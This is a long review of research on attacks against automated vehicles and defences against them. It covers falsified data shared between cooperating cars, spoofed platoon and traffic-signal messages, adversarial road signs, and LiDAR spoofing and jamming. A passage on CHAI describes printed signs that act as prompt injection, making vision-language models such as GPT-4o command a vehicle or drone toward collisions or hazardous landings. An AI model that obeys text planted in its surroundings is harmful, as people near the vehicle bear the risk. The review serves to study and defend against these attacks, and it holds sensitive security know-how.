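Cars can combine their data at three stages. In early fusion, they exchange raw LiDAR points, and each car runs its detector on the combined point cloud. In intermediate fusion, each car's neural network converts the points into a feature map, a grid of numbers describing each patch of road, and the cars exchange these maps. In late fusion, each car detects objects on its own and sends only a list of boxes. Raw points keep the most detail but need the most bandwidth, while boxes need the least. Most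 recent research uses intermediate fusion as a compromise.

The stage at which vehicles share data determines what a dishonest member can change. In *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023) assume an attacker who controls one vehicle in the group and wants the others to detect a nonexistent car at a chosen place or miss a real one. They tested each attack on 300 simulated scenes with three to five cooperating vehicles.

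| Design | What the attacker changes | Invented a car | Erased a car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | Its own LiDAR points | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Intermediate fusion | The numbers in its feature map | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Late fusion | Its list of boxes | 98.7% | 0.3% |

In late fusion, an attacker can invent a car by adding a box to the list they share. Erasing a real car almost never works, because the attacker can only leave it off their own list, and any honest vehicle that sees the car will still report it. But the attacker can change where a real car appears to be. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) points out that a slightly shifted box can replace the correct one, because the software keeps only one of several overlapping boxes.

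In early fusion, the false points have to look like a real LiDAR scan, so the attacker calculates where the laser beams would have hit a fake car and moves the points there, one per beam. Erasing a real car is harder because the honest vehicles' points remain on it. When the attacker only replaced their own points on the car with points on the ground, the car disappeared in 5% of cases. Zhang, Jin and colleagues therefore placed the points on an odd shape, optimized in advance so that the detector would not recognize a car in the combined point cloud, and concentrated them near the honest vehicles' points.

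In intermediate fusion, the attacker has white-box access because every member needs a copy of the model to take part. The attacker can therefore use gradients to calculate a harmful change to the feature map. Time is short because a LiDAR completes a scan every 100 milliseconds, and the other cars' current data arrives too late to use. The team instead calculated each change from the previous scan and shifted it to follow the target, which took 89 milliseconds on average.

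These success rates are lenient because they count an invented car whenever the detector's box overlapped the chosen place at all. The team also recorded data from three real cars on a test track and added the attacks afterwards. In one scene, Baidu's Apollo software stopped for an invented car. In another, it pulled out in front of a real car that the attack had erased, and a collision followed in the replay.

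### Checking detections against free road

Zhang, Jin and colleagues also propose a defence, CAD, in which every vehicle sends a small map that marks each part of the road as free, occupied or unknown. The receiving car looks for places that one vehicle marks as free and another as occupied. It then merges the maps and compares them with the detected objects. A detected object on free road suggests that the object was invented, and an occupied patch with no detected object suggests that one was erased. The attacker can send a false map too, but the maps from honest vehicles will still conflict with the false object.

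According to the paper's abstract, CAD detected 91.5% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 3%, although in the detailed results for the simulated scenes, the detection rate for each of the team's own attacks was 81% to 84%. CAD can't check places that no honest vehicle sees. If only one car can see behind a parked van, for example, there is no second map to compare with its report. Such gaps were rare in the simulated scenes, where maps from honest vehicles covered 95.6% of the area within 30 metres of the victim.

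Maps can also disagree when no vehicle is sharing false data. A car travelling at 15 m/s moves 1.5 metres between two scans, so two vehicles that scan at slightly different times record it in different places. When the team added such delays and kept false alarms below 5%, CAD detected 35% of false objects without correcting for the cars' motion and 60% with the correction. Small objects also caused problems, and false alarms rose by about 12 percentage points in tests with pedestrians.

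### Why a half-metre shift escapes

Zhang, Zhang and Mao designed an attack called PosePert that slightly shifts the reported position of a real car instead of inventing one. An invented car 4 metres long and 1.8 metres wide on an empty road would cover 7.2 square metres that other vehicles mark as free, well above CAD's alarm threshold of about 2.7 square metres. Shifting a real car of the same size half a metre sideways creates a conflict of only 0.5 × 4 = 2 square metres, which is too small to trigger the alarm.

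Other defences match boxes by their intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Here the true and shifted boxes share 1.3 × 4 = 5.2 square metres out of 2.3 × 4 = 9.2, an intersection over union of 0.57. A defence that accepts this much overlap as a match will treat the difference as ordinary measurement error.

Defences that compare whole feature maps fail for a different reason. The map has about 140,000 cells, and the attack changes fewer than 0.3% of them, so averaging over the map almost hides the change. LUCIA, one such defence, lowered the attacker's trust score only from 0.509 to 0.494.

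To shift the car's apparent position, the attacker simulates LiDAR scans of the car at the false position from four imaginary viewpoints and converts them into features. Because the honest vehicles still send features for the true position, the attacker multiplies the false features by 2 or 3 to outweigh the true ones. A small neural network then corrects the remaining errors. The calculation takes about 36 milliseconds.

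The team tested single frames with random shifts of 0.5 to 2 metres. An attack counted as successful if the detected box had an intersection over union above 0.5 with the box the attacker wanted. PosePert succeeded in 75% to 94% of cases on three simulated fusion models and in 76% on recordings from real vehicles. An older gradient attack met the same criterion in 9% to 15% of the simulated cases, although on average it moved the boxes no closer to the target. In some cases the unmoved box probably overlapped the target enough already, so the effect of PosePert is somewhat smaller than its success rate suggests.

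An attack can work even when the attacker and the victim use different models. In a system that translates between different models, an attack trained on one model succeeded against another in 87.5% of cases.

### From a small shift to the brakes

A single shifted bounding box rarely makes a car brake, so the longer attack by Zhang, Zhang and Mao spans several frames, with the error in each limited to half a metre. The attacker picks a car in the lane beside the victim, predicts how the traffic will move, plans three frames of false positions for that car and revises the plan after each frame.

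If the error grows from zero to half a metre in 0.3 seconds, the tracker calculates that the neighbouring car is moving sideways at about 1.7 m/s. If the prediction software extends this movement for 2 seconds, it places the car another 3.3 metres to the side, almost a full lane. In the team's tests, shifts within the half-metre limit built up to about 1.4 metres of tracking error, which led to an average error of 3 to 5 metres in the predicted path.

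The team first applied the attack to recorded traffic, where the victim couldn't react. They counted a case as dangerous if the predicted path came within 3 metres of the victim. This happened in 19% to 50% of cases in the simulated recordings, depending on the fusion model and the attacker's access to the prediction model. In recordings from real vehicles, the range was 7% to 11%.

The software then drove the victim car in a closed-loop test in the CARLA simulator. When the attack shifted a neighbouring car's apparent position towards the victim's lane, the victim braked needlessly on 9 of 12 clear roads. Its speed fell by an average of 11.7 km/h, or about half, within a second. The opposite attack shifted a stopped car's apparent position out of the victim's lane. In 4 of 10 cases the victim braked late, with less than 1.5 seconds left before a collision instead of 2.6. In the worst case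 it was still travelling at 22 km/h a tenth of a second before impact.

These counts are small, and the attacker was the only other member of the group, so no honest third car could contradict it. The test also used a modular driving stack, where the error grew in the tracker. An end-to-end model has no separate tracker in which this could happen.

CAD had caught 47% to 73% of the larger single-frame shifts in simulation, but it caught only 5% to 13% of attacks kept within the half-metre limit. Two defences that compare features caught less than 10% of these attacks. The team's own defence, PoseGuard, compares features only inside the boxes around objects that could affect the car's path, so the rest of the map doesn't dilute the difference. With false alarms in 5% of clean cases, PoseGuard caught 58% to 84% of the half-metre attacks in simulation and 49% to 53% on real recordings.

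PoseGuard mainly detects the amplified features. If the attacker doesn't amplify them, PoseGuard detects only 9% to 15% of single-frame attacks, but the attack then succeeds in 42% to 68% of cases instead of 75% to 94%. The defence therefore pushes the attacker towards a weaker attack. False alarms could also be a problem, because at ten frames a second, a 5% rate for one checked object would mean one every two seconds. PoseGuard has two earlier filters that should prevent many of these, but the team measured the rate without them.

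A simpler remedy would be for the victim car to rely on its own LiDAR, since the shifted car is less than 10 metres away and often visible. Zhang, Zhang and Mao discuss this option but say it remains unclear how a car can reliably ignore outside data about visible objects without losing the information it needs about hidden ones.

### Making an honest car look dishonest

Most of these defences assume that a vehicle whose data conflicts with the others' is deliberately sending false data. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attacker outside the group can exploit this without sending any data. In the TrustFlip attack, the attacker drives through traffic with an object that a LiDAR detector recognises as a car from the side but not from directly behind. A car following the object honestly reports that it detects nothing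 there, while cars in other lanes report a vehicle. The defence then reduces the following car's influence or excludes its data.

One version of the object is two parallel boards, each about as long as a car, with a gap between them. Laser beams from behind pass through the gap and hit the road, while beams from the side hit a board. Another version is a car-shaped body with an altered rear, and a third is a small panel mounted behind an ordinary car.

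To refine a shape, the team minimised

α × average of −log(1 − c) over views from behind + β × average of −log(c) over other views,

where c is the detector's confidence that the object is a car. The first term rewards low confidence from behind, and the second rewards high confidence from elsewhere. The two aims conflict on surfaces visible from both directions, so the team started with shapes that already met one aim and optimized only for the other. The boards, for example, are already nearly invisible from behind, so α is 0.

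The table gives the attack's highest success rate against each of four defences in simulation. It also shows how often each defence flagged the honest car when the object was an ordinary car, and how often the attack still succeeded with the team's remedy in place.

| Defence | What it compares | Ordinary car | TrustFlip | TrustFlip with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATE | Tracked objects over ten frames | 12.9% | 87.8% | 28.6% |
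| LUCIA | Whole feature maps | 36.6% | 57.5% | 10.3% |
| MADE | Detections and reconstructed features | 9.9% | 52.1% | 9.2% |
| CAD | Maps of free and occupied road | not given | 50.8% | 0.5% |

The rates don't all use the same definition of success. For CAD, an attack succeeded if the defence reported a conflict at the object's location, while for MATE the honest car's trust score had to fall below a threshold. The highest rate, 87.76%, comes from one defence on simulated data. On recordings from real vehicles, MATE flagged the honest car in 55% of cases, compared with 28% for an ordinary car. Real sensor noise makes data from honest cars disagree more often, but it also interrupts the steady disagreement that the attack needs.

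The attacker doesn't have to aim the object perfectly, since the car-shaped version still succeeded against MATE in 86% of cases with random heading errors of up to 10 degrees. Preparing the object is more demanding, because the attacker must know the detection model and, for some versions, the inner workings of the defence. The team also built full-size versions of the boards and the mounted panel. In LiDAR scans with everything stationary, the detector missed both from behind but detected them from the side.

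### What the group loses

Losing an honest member matters only if no other member can detect the same objects. Liu and colleagues measured the loss by average precision, a score from 0% to 100% that rises as a detector finds more real objects and reports fewer false ones. When they excluded one car from every frame, the score fell by 5 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model.

TrustFlip reduced the score by up to 6 points. This largest loss occurred with LUCIA, but false blame probably doesn't explain it, because LUCIA blamed the honest car almost as often with an ordinary car present (31.7% of frames) as with the object (32.9%). The object probably reduced the score directly by fooling the detectors. The evidence that false blame lowered the score is stronger for MADE, where blame rose from 10% to 52% and the score fell by 5.8 points, though the object's direct effect may account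 for part of this loss too.

An average score also hides the errors that matter most for safety. If the excluded car is the only one that can see a pedestrian behind a van, the group no longer detects her, but the average over thousands of objects hardly changes.

### Sensitivity and false blame

If two cars report an object and a third doesn't, the third may be hiding the object or unable to see it. The reports are the same in both cases, so no rule based only on them can distinguish the two. Models of Byzantine agreement assume a limit on how many members may lie, but here a majority can wrongly blame a car even when nobody in the group is lying.

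Making a defence less sensitive means that it wrongly blames fewer honest cars but also misses more false data. When Liu and colleagues made LUCIA average its features over larger areas, TrustFlip succeeded less often, because the averaging diluted the difference the attack had created. The averaging also hides the cars that PosePert shifts. ROBOSAC compares the detections in a whole scene, so one disputed object rarely led it to exclude the honest car. For the same reason, it would probably miss one car that a dishonest member had invented.

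This dilemma applies to adjusting a given defence, but a defence can both miss lies and be prone to false blame. MATE caught at most 5% of PosePert's single-frame shifts, and it was also the defence that TrustFlip fooled most often. It accepts boxes that overlap, so it misses a shifted car, but it reacts strongly when a car reports no box. The two teams set their thresholds differently, so this comparison is only approximate, but it suggests that a better design could improve on MATE in both respects.

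Liu and colleagues propose a remedy, TrustReflect, in which each car runs the group's defence on its own output and marks any suspicious area as uncertain. The other cars then ignore that area when they assess whether to trust the car. This reduced the success of TrustFlip by 35% to 100%, depending on the defence and the object. A malicious car could also mark an area as uncertain to avoid losing trust. Its false data there would have no effect, but it could still withhold a true report of a pedestrian without being penalised.

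### Several dishonest members

Comparing members' data becomes less reliable when several members send false data. *GLST* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Where2comm, an intermediate-fusion system that saves bandwidth by sending only the parts of the feature map that seem most useful. An attacker can make false features look useful, so the system may send them and then give them extra weight.

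LUCIA assesses each car by how much its features differ from those of all the others, so several attackers that send similar features can make one another look normal. The team's defence, GLST, combines three measurements: the difference between whole feature maps, the difference in areas where the receiving car detects something but is unsure what it is, and the similarity between the sender's pattern in those areas and the receiver's own. The receiving car's data serves as a fixed reference that attackers can't override, however many there are.

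The table gives average precision on a scale from 0 to 1, for boxes with an intersection over union of at least 0.5. Without an attack or a defence, the system scored 0.91. The attacks use features that look genuine but hide real objects and add false ones.

| Defence | 1 attacker | 2 attackers | 3 attackers | 4 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| ROBOSAC | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
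| LUCIA | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| GLST | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

LUCIA was slightly better than GLST against one attacker but failed against two, giving honest cars an average trust of 0.68 and dishonest ones 0.62. GLST's averages against two attackers were 0.32 and 0.02. ROBOSAC scored better against two attackers than against one, which may be partly due to chance because it tests random subsets of the group.

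Each attacker worked independently, although He and colleagues present their results as evidence about coordinated attackers too. A coordinated group could agree on one false object and place it in the same spot in every message. All the data was simulated.

GLST uses the receiving car as its reference and makes its two detailed checks only where that car's own features respond strongly, so the checks offer little protection in areas hidden from it. The experiment didn't test whether an object like TrustFlip's could make an honest member look unlike the receiver.

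### False messages in a platoon

Cars in a closely spaced platoon can share their speed and acceleration, so a false message can cause a crash without causing an error in any perception model. Suppose two cars travel 10 metres apart at 25 m/s, and the front car reports its acceleration by radio so that the car behind can brake almost immediately. The front car brakes at 6 m/s² but reports that it is holding its speed. If the following car takes half a second to detect the braking with its radar and then brakes equally hard, it needs 12.5 metres more than the front car to stop, and the two collide. With a truthful message and a delay of 0.1 seconds, it would need only 2.5 metres more.

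Radar can therefore contradict the false message, but too late to prevent a collision when the gap is so short. A gap of more than 12.5 metres would prevent this collision but reduce the benefit of driving close together.

In a simulation by Pirani and colleagues, extra radio links let a platoon tolerate a faulty member. Such links help more with slower decisions than with braking, because the cars must exchange messages repeatedly to agree, and the others would have to notice the braking before they could contradict the front car.

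### Traffic signals that trust vehicle messages

False messages can also affect cars outside the group through roadside equipment. In *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2018) studied a congestion attack on I-SIG, a traffic signal system sponsored by the US Department of Transportation. I-SIG uses the position and speed that vehicles broadcast to calculate when each will reach the junction, then chooses the order and length of the green lights to minimise total delay. Its optimisation algorithm is hand-written, so the attack does not exploit a learned model.

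The attacker is a single car, possibly parked nearby, that has a valid certificate but reports a false position and speed. In simulation, its messages increased total delay by up to 68.1%. I-SIG normally reduces delay by 26.6%, so the attack can raise delay to as much as 0.734 × 1.681 = 1.234 times what it would be without I-SIG, an increase of 23.4%.

One car can have this effect on a junction with over 100 vehicles because I-SIG plans only a limited number of stages ahead, as it has just a few seconds to calculate each plan on a small roadside computer. Within those stages, it first minimises the number of vehicles left unserved, then minimises delay. A false vehicle with a very late reported arrival time can therefore keep one light green while real cars wait at the others. Chen and colleagues call this the last vehicle advantage.

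A faster computer would not remove the problem while many cars lack radios. If fewer than 95% of vehicles send messages, I-SIG uses the messages it receives to estimate the positions of the other vehicles. A false report of a car stopped far from the junction could then make I-SIG infer a whole queue of cars that don't exist. The team simulated such attacks using the layout of a real junction and one hour of its traffic, counted from video. Queues in the turning lanes spilled over and blocked entire approaches, and 22% of vehicles took more than seven minutes for a trip that normally takes half a minute.

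The signal hardware enforces minimum and maximum green times regardless of the messages it receives, which limits how far the attacker can distort the timing of any one light. The measured harm was congestion, and the study doesn't show that false messages could cause a collision at the junction.

*Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks on Connected Vehicle Based Traffic Signal* (2020) relaxed the assumption that the attacker knows the control software, and simulated a black-box attack on the same system. The attack's decision trees use features such as the expected arrival time of the last vehicle, which was behind the weakness that Chen and colleagues had found.

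Chen and colleagues suggest more robust algorithms for the years when many cars lack radios, more powerful roadside computers, and sensors under the road operator's control to check the messages. *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*, by Shen, Wan and colleagues, develops the last idea by combining roadside sensors with traffic invariants, which are rules that genuine traffic follows. A camera showing an empty lane could contradict a report of a car waiting there. An attacker could sway a vote among cars by buying more vehicles, but couldn't add cameras this way because they belong to the road operator.

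### How far such sharing has spread

Simple status messages have come closer to everyday use than shared sensor data. Chen and colleagues report that by 2018 engineers had tested I-SIG at real junctions in Anthem, Arizona, and Palo Alto, California, and the US government was funding small deployments of connected-vehicle systems at three sites. They cite an estimate that it would take 25 to 30 years for 95% of vehicles to have the necessary radios, so traffic signals would have to rely on estimated positions for vehicles without radios for a long time.

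Zhang, Jin and colleagues described road trials of collaborative perception in Germany, France, the United States and Japan in 2023, and Ford and Baidu had collected real-world datasets for it. SAE International published a standard for sharing sensor data between vehicles in 2022. But the attacks and defences in these experiments ran on research software, and Zhang, Zhang and Mao note that commercial systems may have defences that their makers haven't disclosed. The results apply to designs that manufacturers might adopt, and they don't show that any car now on sale would brake because a nearby car's apparent position had been shifted.

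## Tests on real vehicles and sensors

A simulator includes only the optics, delays and software that its developers built into it. In a physical test, a printed pattern has to work despite glare, lens distortion and the car's own motion. Production cars also run proprietary software that researchers can't copy into a simulator. But physical tests are slow, costly and sometimes dangerous, so researchers run few of them and usually drive at low speed.

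### Small vehicles with the attacker already inside

Nguyen and colleagues used two small research vehicles, a JetRacer and a Yahboom X3, and took their measurements on the X3. A neural network predicts a point on the road ahead from the camera image, and a simple controller steers towards that point. The team ran each attack ten times, with 5 seconds of normal driving followed by 8 seconds under attack. For most of the attacks, they assumed that an intruder already had access to the vehicle's software.

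The table shows how far the steering values differed from normal on average, on the vehicle's own scale, and how the attacks affected the onboard computer.

| Attack | Steering deviation | Processing time | Frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 | – | – |
| Model's output overwritten | 0.723 | +2% | −0.3% |
| Image altered in ten gradient steps | 0.419 | +3,360% | −69% |
| Camera image replaced with a synthetic one | 0.342 | +9% | −1% |
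| False lane lines projected onto the track | 0.274 | −6.5% | +4% |
| Image altered in one gradient step | 0.272 | +24% | −21% |
| Noise added to the image | 0.196 | +8% | −1% |
| Camera frames dropped | 0.083 | +25% | −75% |

Overwriting the model's output caused the largest average deviation and took almost no computing time, although its effect varied greatly between runs. A more robust model would not protect against this attack. Nguyen and colleagues suggested, but did not test, authenticating steering commands, limiting how fast they can change and comparing them with the model's original output.

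Processing time rose so much because the attack program ran on the vehicle's own computer. An intruder who calculated the altered images elsewhere might not cause this rise, so a monitor shouldn't depend on it. The attack started from random changes to the image, and its ten steps could then shift each pixel by at most a tenth of the largest random change. Much of the steering error may therefore come from the random changes.

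The team didn't measure how far the vehicle strayed from its path. The ten-step attack often made the steering swing rapidly from side to side, which can produce a large average steering deviation even when the vehicle travels almost straight. Projecting lane lines doesn't require breaking into the vehicle's computer and hardly affected its load, so monitoring that load wouldn't reveal the attack. But the vehicle drove under controlled artificial light, and daylight could make projected lines much fainter.

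### Signs that a model treats as instructions

Vehicles that use vision-language models can also mistake plain text for a command. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this on a small robotic vehicle with another robot blocking its way. The correct command was to stop, but the attacker's printed sign told the vehicle to proceed. Unlike the backdoor in DriveVLM, this attack requires no access to the training data. The table shows how often two general-purpose models gave the command the attacker wanted.

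| Position of the sign | GPT-4o | InternVL |
|---|---|---|
| No sign | 4.3% | 17.4% |
| On the robot ahead | 87.8% | 54.3% |
| Beside the path | 92.5% | 42.1% |

One of GPT-4o's answers mentioned that moving forward could cause a collision, but then cited the sign as evidence that doing so was safe.

The attacker can query the model and knows the written instructions its developers gave it, but not its parameters. A second language model suggests short phrases, and a search program looks for the combination of phrase and colours for the sign that works best across a set of images. In a simulated task where a drone must choose a safe roof to land on, signs optimized this way succeeded in 73% of the original images and 71% of new ones. Signs optimized for a single image succeeded in 84% of the originals but 48% of new images.

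Many signs failed. When pedestrians were on a crossing, signs reading "Go Onward" and "Proceed" did not change GPT-4o's decision to stop, though "Proceed" worked in different colours. Wording mattered more than colour. In the roof task, signs with poorly chosen words succeeded 6% of the time even in optimized colours, while well-chosen words succeeded 26% of the time in plain colours and 73% in optimized ones. The team also showed one successful sign each in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English.

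The figures for the robot come from photographs taken from its position, so they count wrong commands rather than collisions. The team didn't test a blank or harmless sign, which would have shown how much of the effect came from the text. A closed-loop simulation gives some evidence about behaviour: a drone always chose the clear roof when there was no sign, but flew to the hazardous one in 92% of runs with a sign reading "Safe to land". Neither test included a separate emergency brake or similar safeguard, which might override a bad command.

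Vehicles have to respond to temporary signs, including those held by road workers, so they can't ignore all text. Burbano and colleagues also consider it impractical to authenticate everyone who might direct traffic on a public street. They argue that the model has to check whether an instruction is appropriate in its situation, but they didn't test a defence.

### Three attacks on four production cars

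Researchers have claimed for years that their attacks work on production cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs consistently fooled a commercial recognition system in real driving. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, list two later attacks, each of which its developers tried on a single model of production car. The team therefore tested whether such attacks work on different cars.

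The team borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. The cars were four of these five models: Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. An agreement with the manufacturers prevents the team from saying which four. The team reproduced three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, which use stickers to hide a sign from a detector. Because the cars' own software was secret, they designed each attack on two publicly available detection models. They then drove past each altered sign three times. An attack counted as successful if the car's display failed to show the sign when the driver needed it.

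| Car | Signs it can recognise | Attack set-ups tested | Set-ups that worked | Sign memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 6 | 0 | No |
| C2 | Stop, speed limit | 12 | 2 | Yes |
| C3 | Speed limit | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| C4 | Speed limit | 6 | 0 | Yes |

All four cars recognised the unaltered signs every time. Of the 30 attack set-ups, 28 failed in all three runs, for an overall success rate of 6.7%. The original papers reported an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred to unfamiliar models. These figures aren't directly comparable, because most of the original tests counted a detector's errors in individual images, while the new ones checked what the driver saw.

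An attack's success on academic models was a poor predictor of its success on the cars. FTE had the highest reported transfer rate, 89.8%, and its developers had fooled an unnamed production car with it, but it never worked in these tests. RP2 had the lowest rate, 18.9%, yet one version of it hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs, as did one version of SIB. Neither RP2 nor SIB hid the speed-limit sign from C2, and the team couldn't explain why.

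Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is too high because they added up the sales of five brands, although they tested cars from only four, and treated one model as representative of each brand. They reported their findings to the manufacturers, who may have changed the software since.

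### Why hiding a sign is harder than faking one

The team suspected that the cars were storing signs they had detected. To test this, they parked each car, showed it a sign for 1 or 3 seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and then drove past the place where it had stood. C2, C3 and C4 behaved as if the sign were still there. Object trackers typically drop an object less than 3 seconds after they stop detecting it, but these cars stored the sign until they passed its location.

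An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car has to keep it hidden for the whole approach. Let m be the number of periods in the approach that are long enough for the car to store the sign, and let x be the chance that a patch hides the sign during one period. If the periods are independent, the sign stays hidden throughout with probability xᵐ. A false sign has to register only once, so if it has the same chance x in each period, it succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ. If x = 0.8 and m = 5, the real sign stays hidden 33% of the time, while the false sign registers more than 99.9% of the time.

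Wang and colleagues applied this reasoning to measurements of printed stop signs, using attacks designed with full knowledge of the detector.

| Attack | Frames in which the sign was hidden, averaged over distance | Estimated chance of hiding it throughout |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

These estimates may be too low, because a detector's misses tend to come in runs.

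Sign memory can't fully explain the results on the cars. C1 resisted every attack without it, and C2, the only car that any attack fooled, had it. Another reason the attacks failed is probably that they didn't transfer well to the cars' detectors.

The low speed of the tests favoured the cars with memory. For safety, the team drove at 8 km/h (5 mph) on the roof of a car park, in sunny weather. At that speed a car takes about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres to a sign, compared with just over 2 seconds at 48 km/h. If a car needs one second to store a sign and x is 0.8, the patch hides the sign for the whole approach in about 5% of cases at the lower speed and 60% at the higher. A patch that failed on the roof might therefore work on an ordinary road.

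### Projected images and road patches

If a car stores a sign after one second, a false sign could affect the car long after the sign disappears. In 2020, *Phantom of the ADAS*, by Nassi and colleagues, described attacks on driver-assistance systems that use projected images lasting a split second. Wang and colleagues calculated that, with sign memory, a printed false stop sign from the SIB research would succeed 64% of the time on average against six academic models that it wasn't designed for. They did not test false signs on their four cars.

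If a car remembers the signs it detects, a defence against hidden signs needs to reveal each sign only once during the approach, but a defence against false signs has to reject them every time. The car could also check a new sign against its map, but the map won't include temporary signs.

According to Nguyen and colleagues, Sato and colleagues showed in 2021 that road patches patterned like dirt could make an automated lane-centring system steer out of its lane before a driver had time to react. This result and the split-second images predate the cars that Wang and colleagues tested, so neither shows how current production software would respond. The Yahboom test with projected lane lines shows only that the basic idea still works against a small, camera-only vehicle without defences.

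### False and missing LiDAR returns

A LiDAR sensor measures distance by timing a laser pulse. If the echo arrives after time t, the object is at a distance d = ct/2, where c is the speed of light. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) explains that the sensor can't distinguish an attacker's light from a real echo if the light arrives while the sensor is detecting echoes. A real echo from 20 metres away takes about 133 billionths of a second, so a false pulse that arrives after half that time creates a point 10 metres away. Enough such points in the right places can look like a car.

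An attacker can also hide real objects from a LiDAR. The method in *You Can't See Me* (2022) relies on the sensor discarding echoes from very short distances. The attacker creates false echoes inside this range, which displace the real ones and are then discarded. Another method floods the sensor with so many pulses that it loses the real echo among them. Kim and Kaur (2024), in *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception*, point out that a LiDAR treats a missing echo as the absence of an object.

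Early tests used older sensors at close range. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) reproduced an earlier attack on one such sensor and found that it could reliably place only a few dozen false points. When these points were placed without regard to how the detector worked, Baidu's Apollo software did not detect an obstacle. False points in the raw data therefore do not prove that the car would brake.

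These attacks also depend on predicting when the sensor will fire. Many newer sensors vary this timing at random, which defeats attacks that have to be synchronised with the sensor. Some also use pulse fingerprinting, which adds a pattern to the pulses so that the sensor can recognise its own echoes. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) notes that manufacturers introduced both features to prevent interference between LiDARs.

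Flooding attacks don't require precise synchronisation. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey, describes how researchers used flooding to remove objects from the data of newer sensors with random timing. Fingerprinting was a much more effective defence than random timing. The flooding attack, which Sato and colleagues published in 2024, succeeded only 2.1% of the time against sensors with fingerprinting.

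### Newer sensors and faster cars

In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) developed an adaptive version of the attack that concentrates its pulses on the moments when the sensor scans the object to be hidden. Sending more pulses in that short time makes it more likely that some will match the fingerprint by chance. The attacker needs only a rough idea of when the sensor will scan the object. In tests on three commercial sensors with fingerprinting, the attack removed over 96% of the points in an area 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high.

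The chip in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* chooses new random parameters for each laser shot. Its design assumes that an attacker may know how the defence works but can't predict these choices. A more complex fingerprint would also be harder to match, but it would need more pulses, and the extra laser power could harm people's eyes or force the manufacturer to reduce the sensor's range.

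Sato and colleagues also attacked moving vehicles from the roadside. In the earlier physical tests they reviewed, the target vehicle approached at no more than 5 km/h and the attacker was at most 15 metres away. Their system could aim at a car 110 metres away.

| Attack | Victim's speed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flooding | 60 km/h | At least 96% success until the car was 20 metres away |
| Adaptive flooding | Up to 60 km/h | 100% success until the car was 40 metres away |
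| False points | 60 km/h | More than 1,000 points added |
| Removal, with Autoware driving | 5 km/h | The car failed to detect a mock car the size of an SUV and hit it |

The team gives the braking distance at 60 km/h as 20 metres. If the hidden obstacle is close to the attacker and the flooding works until the car is 20 metres away, the car has no time to react. If the obstacle reappears at 40 metres, the car has 20 metres, or 1.2 seconds, in which to detect it and start braking. The adaptive attack's 100% result is therefore less dangerous than it seems, unless the attack also works at shorter distances.

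At 60 km/h, the team measured how the attack affected the sensor data and the detector. The crash shows that a missing object can lead to a collision when Autoware controls the car, but it happened at 5 km/h. Sato and colleagues say on their project page that they kept the speed this low to avoid damaging the test site. The sensor in the crash test was also not one of the three models with fingerprinting. No test combined high speed, a fingerprinting sensor and a car under software control.

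The test conditions also favoured the attacker. The team had exclusive use of a private road and ran the Autoware tests only at night. The aiming system assumed a straight, flat road and a known sensor height. On a public road, other vehicles could block the laser, and hills or bends would make aiming harder.

A vehicle doesn't always crash when its LiDAR misses an object. In the attack graph of the 2025 review *SoK*, a crash requires that LiDAR dominate the sensor fusion and that the object go undetected almost continuously at close range. A camera that still detects the object could prevent the collision if the fusion software gives the camera enough weight.

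Attackers can also use false LiDAR points to corrupt localization. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports the first such attack on a real robot's positioning system during a long drive. The attack looks for places where matching one scan to the next is most vulnerable. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) extends it to a wider range of surroundings, but assumes a known scan pattern and may be less effective against sensors with random timing or fingerprints. The defence in the same paper suppressed sudden position errors, but its best settings were hard to choose for an unfamiliar route.

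Software that detects a flooding attack on a lidar still has to manage without the missing measurements. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* describes the point cloud under such an attack as almost random noise, with too little structure to recover the scene. It therefore tries to reconstruct the scene from the full light signal the sensor receives, before the sensor reduces that signal to points. A car without this ability would have to rely on its cameras and radar until it passed the attacker or stopped.

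## Failures and interference recorded in service

After a failure on a public road, investigators have to work out the cause from recordings, whereas researchers who attack a vehicle in a test already know what they changed. Two federal bodies investigate such failures in the United States. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected accidents and makes recommendations. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles and can investigate a suspected defect, which may lead to a recall. A recall of driving software usually means a wireless update. The company writes the recall report, so the report describes the fault as the company sees it.

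### Tempe and San Francisco

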